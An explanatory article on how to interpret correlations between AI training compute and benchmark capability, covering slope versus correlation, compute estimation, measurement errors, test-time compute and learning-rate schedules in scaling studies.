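# Correlations between training compute and AI capability as evidence of scaling trends

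## What a correlation between compute and capability measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and often plot it against a measure of what the trained model can do, such as an exam score. The two tend to rise together. Many readers take this as evidence that capability scales with compute, meaning that using more compute to train a model will make it more capable by a roughly predictable amount. Whether a plot supports that reading depends a good deal on where its points come from. They may be saved stages of one model's training, finished models that a single team trained to compare, or whatever models companies have released.

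A typical example is *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, a chart by Jean-Stanislas Denain that the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025. It plots released models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, against their estimated training compute. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models score little better than guessing, and some score worse because they fail to follow the answer format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

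The trend is stated per tenfold increase because such charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP looks as wide as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, though the second adds ten times as many operations. A straight line on this kind of chart therefore means that each further gain of the same size takes more compute than the last. On Epoch's trend, going from 40% to 64% takes a hundred times the compute.

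Developers rarely publish a count of operations, so outsiders usually estimate it with the formula C ≈ 6ND. Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

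6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

For models whose developers keep N and D secret the estimates are much rougher.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, also helped popularize plotting results against compute. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. When compute was used efficiently, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89. Their work differs from a chart like Epoch's in two ways. They plotted loss, which training directly reduces, while later charts often plot exam scores. They also chose the size and training length of every model themselves.

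### Slope, correlation and p-value

Epoch's figure of 12 points is the slope b of a straight line, y = a + bx, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute and y is the score. The line is fitted to minimize the sum of the squared errors in the score. Its slope is the expected difference in score between models whose compute differs by a factor of ten.

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the points keep to a straight line:

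r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. The Spearman correlation ρ applies the same formula to ranks (lowest compute, second lowest, and so on), so it reaches 1 whenever a higher x always comes with a higher y, however bent the curve. Taking logarithms of compute leaves Spearman's ρ as it was and usually changes Pearson's r.

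People often confuse correlation with slope, which is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose three models, trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, score 30%, 31% and 32%. The correlation is 1, but the slope is only one point. Suppose three others, trained with the same amounts of compute, score 20%, 50% and 44%. The slope is 12 points, but r is only 0.76 and ρ is 0.5. Someone deciding whether to pay for ten times the compute needs the slope, while someone predicting a particular model's score from its compute also needs to know how far models stray from the line. In Epoch's results, the slope on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, is about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is steeper than on GPQA Diamond, but the trend is much noisier.

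An earlier snapshot of Epoch AI's table, covering models released up to October 2024, has 20 models with both a compute estimate and a GPQA Diamond score. A straight-line fit to those 20 gives a slope of about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, with r at 0.62, R² just under 0.4 and ρ at 0.64. The 95% confidence interval for the slope, roughly the range of slopes consistent with the data, runs from 4 to 18 points. Epoch's published slope of 12 points is similar, but it covers only models above 10^24 FLOP. When the fit to the earlier snapshot is limited to the 14 models at or above that threshold, the slope drops to about 4 points and r to 0.32, and the interval runs from −3 to 11. Much of the 20-model slope therefore comes from the weak models below the threshold, three of which scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch's figure uses a later set of models, including newer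 ones such as DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison still shows how much the slope can change with the choice of models.

The usual test of such a correlation yields a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the hypothesis under test (here, that compute and score have no association). A small p-value is therefore evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. The confidence interval depends on the same assumptions. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value if many were computed from valid models.

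One of those assumptions is that the observations are independent. The test statistic, t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)], counts all n of them as if they were. For r = 0.62 and n = 20, t is about 3.4 and p is below 0.005. But three of the 20 models are Llama 3-70B, its successor Llama 3.1-70B, and Hermes 2 Theta, which another company made by further training a Llama 3 model. Together they provide less evidence than three unrelated models would. If all 20 models provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the same r would give a p-value slightly above 0.05. Successive saved stages of a single training run resemble each other far more than these models do, so the ordinary p-value for a correlation across them can be close to meaningless.

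### Checkpoints of a single run

Models that share most of their training method form a model family. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a family built for research of this kind. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all sizes saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters saved at different points in training.

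A checkpoint study follows one such model throughout training and correlates its score with the compute used so far. The parameter count N is fixed during the run, so compute is 6N times the number of tokens seen. For the largest Pythia model, every thousand training steps add about 2.1 billion tokens and 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Compute is therefore proportional to the step number, so both have the same correlation with the score. If that correlation is 0.95, the score also has a correlation of 0.95 with hours elapsed, provided the machines ran at an even pace, and the effects of compute, steps and time cannot be distinguished from the data.

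Other things change along with compute during a training run. Later checkpoints have been trained on more text and different text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, follows a schedule. Developers now often change the data near the end. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an open language model, describes a late stage in which training restarts on domain-specific mixtures while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Its successor's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a similar stage with 100 billion high-quality tokens from a new pool, including some synthetic mathematics and reasoning examples. If a maths score jumps during that stage, the extra compute is probably not the main reason.

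Checkpoints are useful for studying how a model developed. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints of models from four families on 91 simple tasks and noted when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning late. The order was similar across models, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs. Such agreement between separate runs is much stronger evidence than a high correlation within one run, though it did not hold when they set the threshold relative to each model's own best score. Biderman and colleagues found a different kind of change in Pythia, which a single correlation over the whole run would have hidden. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began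 to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training data, a link absent from their earlier checkpoints.

Researchers have to intervene in a training run to learn about causes from it. Biderman and colleagues did this with data when they reran the last 7% and 21% of Pythia's training with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and a measure of gender bias fell. Doing the same with compute would mean training otherwise identical models for different lengths, each to completion, which would be an experiment rather than a correlational study.

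### Finished models from a controlled experiment

In a controlled study, researchers decide in advance how much compute to give each of several models in one family, then train them all to completion. Pythia's eight finished models are a small example. Each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their compute differs only because their sizes do, by a factor of about 600 between the smallest and largest.

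*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 experiments run at Apple. The main series kept the ratio of tokens (D) to parameters (N) at 20. With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a tenfold increase in compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. In Pythia, a tenfold increase means ten times the parameters and no extra data, so there is no reason to expect the same slope from the two series. Because compute combines model size and amount of data, Krajewski and colleagues also trained models at other ratios and fitted a formula with separate terms for N and D.

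For a fixed ratio, they found that accuracy on a range of benchmarks followed

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy (for multiple-choice tests, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero) and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The curve can start slowly, steepen and then flatten towards 100%, so a straight line in percentage points, like Epoch's, can only be right over part of the range. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) takes another route around that problem. It replaces raw accuracy with an estimate of underlying ability, and this estimate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute on all ten benchmarks tested, for each mixture of training data.

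These studies can support a causal reading because the researchers set the compute themselves, so a model did not get more of it by coming from a better company or a later year. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a causal inference problem. It defines the effect of a change to a training recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe held fixed. It is impossible to observe both outcomes in one run. But when a team trains a small and a large model with the same code and data mixture, the smaller run is a reasonable estimate of what the larger one would have produced with less compute, apart from random variation between runs.

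The correlation measures the combined effect of compute and everything that changes with it. Pythia's learning rate, for instance, is about eight times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and Krajewski and colleagues increased the batch size (the amount of text processed per adjustment) along with the data. This seems harmless if the question is what happens when a competent team scales up by its usual rules, but it is more doubtful whether the result carries over to another training recipe. König and colleagues call this a problem of external validity and regard it as the main threat to experiments on small models. They point to several studies in which a scaling law held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

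### Released models from many developers

Epoch's chart is observational, since the researchers collected data on existing models and did not assign their compute. Almost everything can differ between two points, including the developer, the architecture, the data, the training after the main run and the year. In the snapshot of Epoch AI's table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about a twentieth of that compute. Models can also be missing from the plot for reasons related to their capability. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score in the snapshot, 70%, but is not included in the trend because nobody had an estimate of its compute.

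Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much these differences matter, using 809 models and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in performance. The rest came from the developer, the release period and factors specific to each model. Even within one developer and one period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match a model at the 90th percentile. Scores still rose steeply with compute. A tenfold increase was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to move a model from 50% to about 69%.

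A study like this can show how the field has changed and what score to expect from a released model with a given amount of compute. Interpreting the slope as the effect of compute requires another assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. Here, it means that if developers had trained the high-compute models with little compute, those models would have scored about the same as the actual low-compute models. There is good reason to doubt this. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so the biggest models are mostly also recent ones and benefit from what developers had learned in the meantime. As König and colleagues stress, no amount of observational data can test the assumption by itself. A researcher has to defend it from outside knowledge, by adjusting for factors that might drive both compute and score, or by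 checking the slope against experiments.

The relation between compute and score among released models may also change as training methods change. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a joint piece with writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that the main training run made up 90–99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since begun to rely heavily on other methods, such as training on synthetic data, training on another model's outputs, and extra training in reasoning. Two models with the same compute in their main runs can now differ widely in the training that followed.

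## Errors and omissions in the compute figure and the score

Compute estimates for released models vary a good deal in quality. Benchmark scores are also imperfect, because a benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Errors in either can change the slope of the trend as well as add scatter.

### Estimating training compute

Researchers have two main ways to estimate training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database of models. One is the formula C ≈ 6ND. The other starts from the hardware: it multiplies the chips' total running time by their top speed, then by their utilization, which is the share of that speed they reach in practice (typically 30–50% in large runs). The developers of ImageGPT, for instance, reported about 2,500 days of work on a chip that can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. With an assumed utilization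 of 30%, that gives

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually involve a guess about utilization.

When a developer publishes enough detail, readers can check the two methods against each other. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, the methods give 1.8 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. For Llama 3-70B, they give 6.3 and 9.8 × 10^24, and Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch's table lists Hermes 2 Theta, which is derived from Llama 3-70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, so on the chart the derived model appears to have used less compute than the model it started from.

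The formula also overestimates compute if N includes parameters that the model doesn't use on each token. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion per token, because it is a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to a few of its parts. Epoch counts the 21 billion, for a total of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 236 billion would give a figure 11 times too high.

GPT-4's N and D are secret, and Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a more than fivefold range. The figure for Mistral Large combines a press report of its training cost, a chip rental price from a social media post, and an assumed utilization. Zhipu AI disclosed the number of tokens used to train GLM-4, 10 trillion, but not its parameter count. Epoch's estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP uses someone else's speculative figure of 200 billion parameters, and Epoch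 considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten either way. That hundredfold range is wider than the gap in training compute between DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1-405B.

Epoch labels its database entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude.

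### How errors in compute flatten the slope

Random errors in the compute estimates make the fitted line too flat. A model at the far right of the chart is more likely than most to have an estimate that is too high, so its score really belongs further left. The reverse holds at the far left. The errors stretch the points sideways without stretching them vertically, and the line tilts towards the horizontal. Statisticians call this attenuation:

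measured slope = true slope × var(x) / [var(x) + var(error)],

where x is the base-10 logarithm of true compute and var is the variance, the square of the SD.

If the errors have an SD of 0.4, their variance is 0.16 and a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 2.5. When the models' true compute has an SD of 1.0, the measured slope is 1/1.16, or 86%, of the true one, so a true slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute is measured as about 10. When true compute has an SD of 0.4, the fraction is 0.16/0.32, or half, and the same slope is measured as 6. The correlation is multiplied by the square root of the fraction, which reduces it to 93% of its true value in the first case and 71% in the second. Collecting more models of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the slope.

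Attenuation can't explain most of the drop in slope in Epoch's earlier snapshot, from 11 points to 4 when the fit left out models below 10^24 FLOP. The recorded compute has an SD of 0.60 across all 20 models and 0.50 across the remaining 14. These figures include the errors, so the error variance has to be subtracted before applying the attenuation formula. If the error SD is 0.3, which is probably an overestimate for a set with so many openly documented models, the measured slope would be 75% of the true one in the full set and 64% in the smaller one. That would lower the slope only from 11 points to about 9.

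The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true compute or the score. An error shared by all the estimates, such as a utilization figure that is too high in every one, shifts every point sideways by the same distance and does not change the slope. Errors that rise or fall with capability can bias the slope in either direction.

### Models with no compute figure

Epoch had a compute estimate for only 20 of the 48 models in its GPQA snapshot. Those 20 averaged 33%, and the other 28 averaged 41%. The models without an estimate included o1-preview and the four ranked just below it: o1-mini, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

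Missing models do little harm to the trend if they are missing at random, but they can bias it if developers decide what to report based on the score. Suppose two models score 30% and 40% at 10^24 FLOP, two score 42% and 52% at 10^25, and two score 54% and 64% at 10^26. The slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. If developers don't report any model that scores above 50%, only the first three remain, and the slope falls to 7. If developers instead withhold only their largest runs, whatever the scores, the line is shorter and less certain but not necessarily biased. Readers can't tell from the chart alone which pattern applies.

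Developers have been disclosing less. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Another chapter, *Responsible AI* (2026), reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that compute was among the major gaps.

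Epoch AI sometimes fills in missing compute figures in its database by inferring them from models' benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate compute from the new model's score. This places the new model near the curve by construction, so including it in a study of compute and capability would make the correlation look stronger than it is. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these entries and labels how each estimate was made so that users can identify them.

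### Compute outside the main training run

Epoch defines training compute as the compute used in the main run, called pretraining, and in any later training. It excludes supporting work such as generating synthetic data. In practice, many figures in the GPQA snapshot cover only pretraining and are calculated as 6ND.

Reinforcement learning is probably the most important omission. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from it with extra training in reasoning, scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On a logarithmic scale, 10% more compute is only 0.04 of a tenfold increase, so a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase predicts a gain of about half a point. The actual gain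 was 29 points, though some of it came from letting o1-high reason for longer before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows a similar pattern within one model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining.

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 even though it used less training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to new techniques applied after pretraining.

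Distillation causes a different accounting problem. It trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. A chart that counts only the student's own training would place DistilBERT about 1.5 orders of magnitude to the left of its teacher, at nearly the same height. Epoch notes that Gemini 1.5 Flash "implicitly includes training compute of 1.5 Pro", its teacher, and leaves Flash's compute blank in the table. Counting the teacher's whole run would also be flawed, since one teacher can train many students.

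Synthetic data, text that other models write for use in training, took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4. On a logarithmic compute scale, omitting that quarter moves phi-4 by only about a tenth of the distance that represents a tenfold increase. As with reasoning training, the number of missing operations matters less than how much capability each one added. Counting every operation wouldn't solve this, because the total would still weight reasoning training and pretraining operations equally.

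The compute figure also leaves out the experiments behind a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and other research. The slope on a chart of released models is therefore based on developers who also paid for that research. A newcomer who spent ten times as much on one training run but skipped the research might gain less than the slope suggests.

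### Computation at test time

Models also use computation when they answer questions, and a benchmark score depends on how much the testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures this effect in three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, used five benchmarks and gave each model far more tokens than usual. When the text grew too long for a model to take in at once, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary. Each model made five attempts at every task in which it was told whether each answer was right, and five in which it wasn't. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

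The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from the usual level, or the top of the usual range, to the study's maximum. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, because the budgets were raised by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Maximum in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
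| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath was about as large as the gain associated with ten times the training compute in Epoch's GPQA trend, though the benchmarks are different. TerminalBench's apparent insensitivity may reflect the small increase in its token budget, which rose by only a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a 600-fold increase in the budget made almost no difference, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that other ways of using the tokens might do better.

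Some of the gains depend on a generous scoring rule, which gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, even when it had no way of knowing which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. Feedback also increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

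Newer models often made better use of large test-time compute budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the newer models' advantage, and if those models also had more training compute, the slope will be too low. Comparing old scores from small budgets with new scores from large ones would make it too high, because gains from test-time compute would be attributed to training compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, and reporting a curve of score against test-time compute instead of a single number.

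### Floors, ceilings and pass marks

Random error in the score is less harmful than random error in compute. It scatters the points vertically, which lowers the correlation and widens the confidence interval but leaves the expected slope unchanged. In Epoch's snapshot, most GPQA scores have a measurement SD of 1.5 to 4 points, while the SD across the 20 models with compute estimates is about 10 points, so the noise makes little difference. The limits of the scale are a bigger problem because they make the trend curve.

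Suppose five models with training compute from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, each a factor of ten apart, score 25%, 25%, 25%, 37% and 49% on a four-option test, so the first three are only guessing. From the third model on, the score rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but a straight line fitted to all five rises only 6. The correlation is still 0.88, so a reader couldn't tell from it that a straight line is the wrong shape. In Epoch's snapshot, by contrast, scores below chance, such as Yi-1.5-34B's 6%, made the fitted line steeper, though they reflect trouble with the answer format more than ignorance of science.

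The usual correction for guessing is

Q′ = (Q − Q₀) / (1 − Q₀),

where Q is the raw accuracy and Q₀ the accuracy from guessing. It turns GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond into 11% and Llama 3.1-405B's 51% into 35%, so a score about one and a half times as high becomes one more than three times as high. Krajewski and colleagues measured Q₀ instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. They also left out runs within 5 points of guessing when they fitted their curves for prediction, because those scores were especially noisy. The correction removes the offset, but it can't recover differences between models that are all guessing.

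Scores can't pass 100%, and errors in the answer key can set the ceiling lower. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Not every such error would cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but those that do compress the whole scale. If 10% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that solves everything scores about 90%, and a slope of 12 points shrinks to about 11. Near the ceiling, the trend flattens even if models are still improving, which is easy to mistake for diminishing returns to compute.

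All-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth improvement in skill look like a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and its chance of getting each step right rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% with successive tenfold increases in compute. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is the per-step chance to the tenth power, or about 1%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Someone who saw only these final scores might think a new ability had appeared with the last increase in compute, whereas partial credit would show steady progress. FrontierMath uses all-or-nothing scoring, and Epoch's version also gives no points to a model that reaches the million-token limit without an answer.

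### Why some studies find regular scaling and others don't

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested whether benchmark scores follow regular trends, using 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. They compared scores on each task with the models' loss on a fixed body of text, and looked for a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They found one for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss fell, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

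The trends also depended on choices that seem minor. One comparison used models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models scored higher. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose steadily as loss fell in one team's results but went up and down for the other team, which gave fewer answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one team's results because the models were too similar in loss.

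Krajewski and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion later the same year. Their experiments covered 48 training budgets, and their formula for accuracy fitted all twelve benchmarks. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics problems.

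These results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and asked whether compute predicts score. Lourie and colleagues asked whether loss predicts score, and whether that relation holds when the data or test format changes. Predicting through loss can also add error. In one comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss gave an average error of over 4 points, while predicting accuracy directly from compute gave 1.5.

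Lourie and colleagues also defined a regular trend differently from the Apple team. They count a task as irregular if its scores stay flat and then rise suddenly, partly because such a curve is hard to extrapolate. The Apple formula can fit some of these tasks once a few models score above chance. The Apple team's choice of tasks probably also helped them find regular trends. They used twelve popular benchmarks suited to their training data, which included code and mathematics. When they trained a second series of models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and they fitted curves only to the eight tasks on which models scored more than 10 points above chance.

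Krajewski and colleagues accept most of these limits. They describe their results as conditional on the data mixture and perhaps the recipe, and say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Running their experiment on the 28 irregular tasks would be a good test of the remaining disagreement. For now, their work is good evidence that scores can rise predictably when one team scales up one recipe. Charts of released models more closely resemble what Lourie and colleagues studied, since the data and methods differ from point to point.

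### What item response models change

Part of the irregularity comes from averaging over questions of different difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, models each question separately. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z))),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, z is the difficulty of the question, and d is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

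If d = 1 and ability rises from 0 to 3 across a series of models, one unit for each tenfold increase in compute, the chance of a right answer to an easy question (z = 0) goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. For a hard question (z = 3), it goes from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%. The slope in percentage points therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are. Returns to compute appear to shrink on a benchmark of easy questions and grow on a benchmark of hard ones, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

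*Item Response Scaling Laws* applies this model to 6,612 checkpoints from training runs on 25 data mixtures, with models of up to a billion parameters. The researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which changes more smoothly than a right-or-wrong mark. They used models trained on five of the mixtures to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 37,682 questions. They could then estimate the ability of models trained on the other 20 from 50 questions per benchmark. Ability estimated on the easier half of a benchmark also predicted the scaling curve on the harder half, as it should if both halves measure the same thing.

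The researchers tested how well each method could use small models to predict which of two data mixtures would give the better large model. The item response method did better than an ordinary scaling curve fitted to the same probabilities on four benchmarks, but no better on three others, including MMLU. It produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which the researchers attributed to the questions being too similar. Question difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on the science benchmark ARC Challenge. The HellaSwag result doesn't conflict with the successful fit by Krajewski and colleagues, because telling similar data mixtures apart is harder than tracking one recipe over a wide range of compute.

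Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index use a related idea to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The approach needs answers from many earlier models before it can place a new one, and the difficulties may change if the prompt or the test-time budget does. It also addresses only the score, so errors in the compute estimates attenuate the slope of ability against compute just as they would a slope in raw accuracy.

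## Whether unfinished checkpoints can stand in for finished models

A finished model gives only one point on a chart of capability against compute, and each point requires a whole training run. The same run can also produce a hundred or more checkpoints at almost no extra cost. But a checkpoint from halfway through the run usually performs worse than a model whose developer planned to stop there, even though both have used the same number of operations. The difference comes from the learning rate, which developers change during a run according to its planned length.

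### How the learning rate changes during a run

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A high rate makes quick progress, but the parameters keep overshooting, and part of every adjustment is noise because it is calculated from a small random batch of text. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares the loss to a river valley with steep walls. At a high rate, the model moves quickly along the valley but bounces from wall to wall. Lowering the rate slows the model but reduces the bouncing, so it sinks towards the valley floor and the loss falls.

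Developers try to get both benefits with a schedule. The rate usually climbs from zero to a peak over the first few thousand steps, a phase called warmup, and then declines. The most common form of decline is the cosine schedule:

η(t) = η_max × [0.55 + 0.45 cos(πt/T)],

where η_max is the peak rate, t is the number of steps since warmup, and T is the planned total. The rate starts at its peak and ends at 10% of it. In a run planned for 100,000 steps, the rate at step 50,000 is still 55% of the peak. In a run planned for 50,000 steps, it has already fallen to 10% by then. The model from the shorter run has had time to settle, and the checkpoint from the longer one hasn't.

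In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) trained the same model with cosine schedules of several lengths. At each step count they compared, the schedule that ended there had the lowest loss.

*Faynt* (2026), a study of models that play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, gives an idea of how large the gap can be. A curve fitted to completed cosine runs predicted losses of 0.760 for a model with 10 million parameters and 0.729 for one with 75 million. The researchers' checkpoints had losses of 0.797 and 0.765. They came from runs planned to be much longer, and the learning rate was still above 80% of its peak. Each loss exceeded its prediction by more than the predicted difference between the two models. The schedule may not explain all of this excess, since both runs later began to degrade and the researchers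 stopped them.

The gap also makes the slope too steep, because it shrinks as a run approaches its end. Suppose finished models trained with one, two and four units of compute have losses of 3.00, 2.90 and 2.80, so loss falls by 0.10 per doubling. In a single run of four units, the checkpoints at one and two units might have losses of 3.08 and 2.95, and the final model 2.80. A straight line fitted to these three points falls by 0.14 per doubling. Extending it to eight units gives a loss of about 2.66, but a finished model would reach only 2.70.

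Continuing a cosine run past its planned end wouldn't match a run planned for the longer length from the start. Hägele and colleagues point out that the late improvement in a cosine run comes from the falling learning rate, which by the end is too low for much further progress. Raising it again makes the loss spike, and the model recovers slowly.

### One usable point per run

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, found that models trained worse when the cosine schedule was much longer than the run. Its main analysis therefore matched the schedule to the number of training steps. The paper influenced how other researchers measured scaling. To compare a model's performance across four amounts of training data, they trained it from scratch four times and kept the final loss of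 each run.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, notes that Hoffmann and colleagues themselves used checkpoints from the last 15% of training and interpolated between them. This departs only slightly from using finished models, because a cosine schedule has already lowered the learning rate to about 15% of its peak by then.

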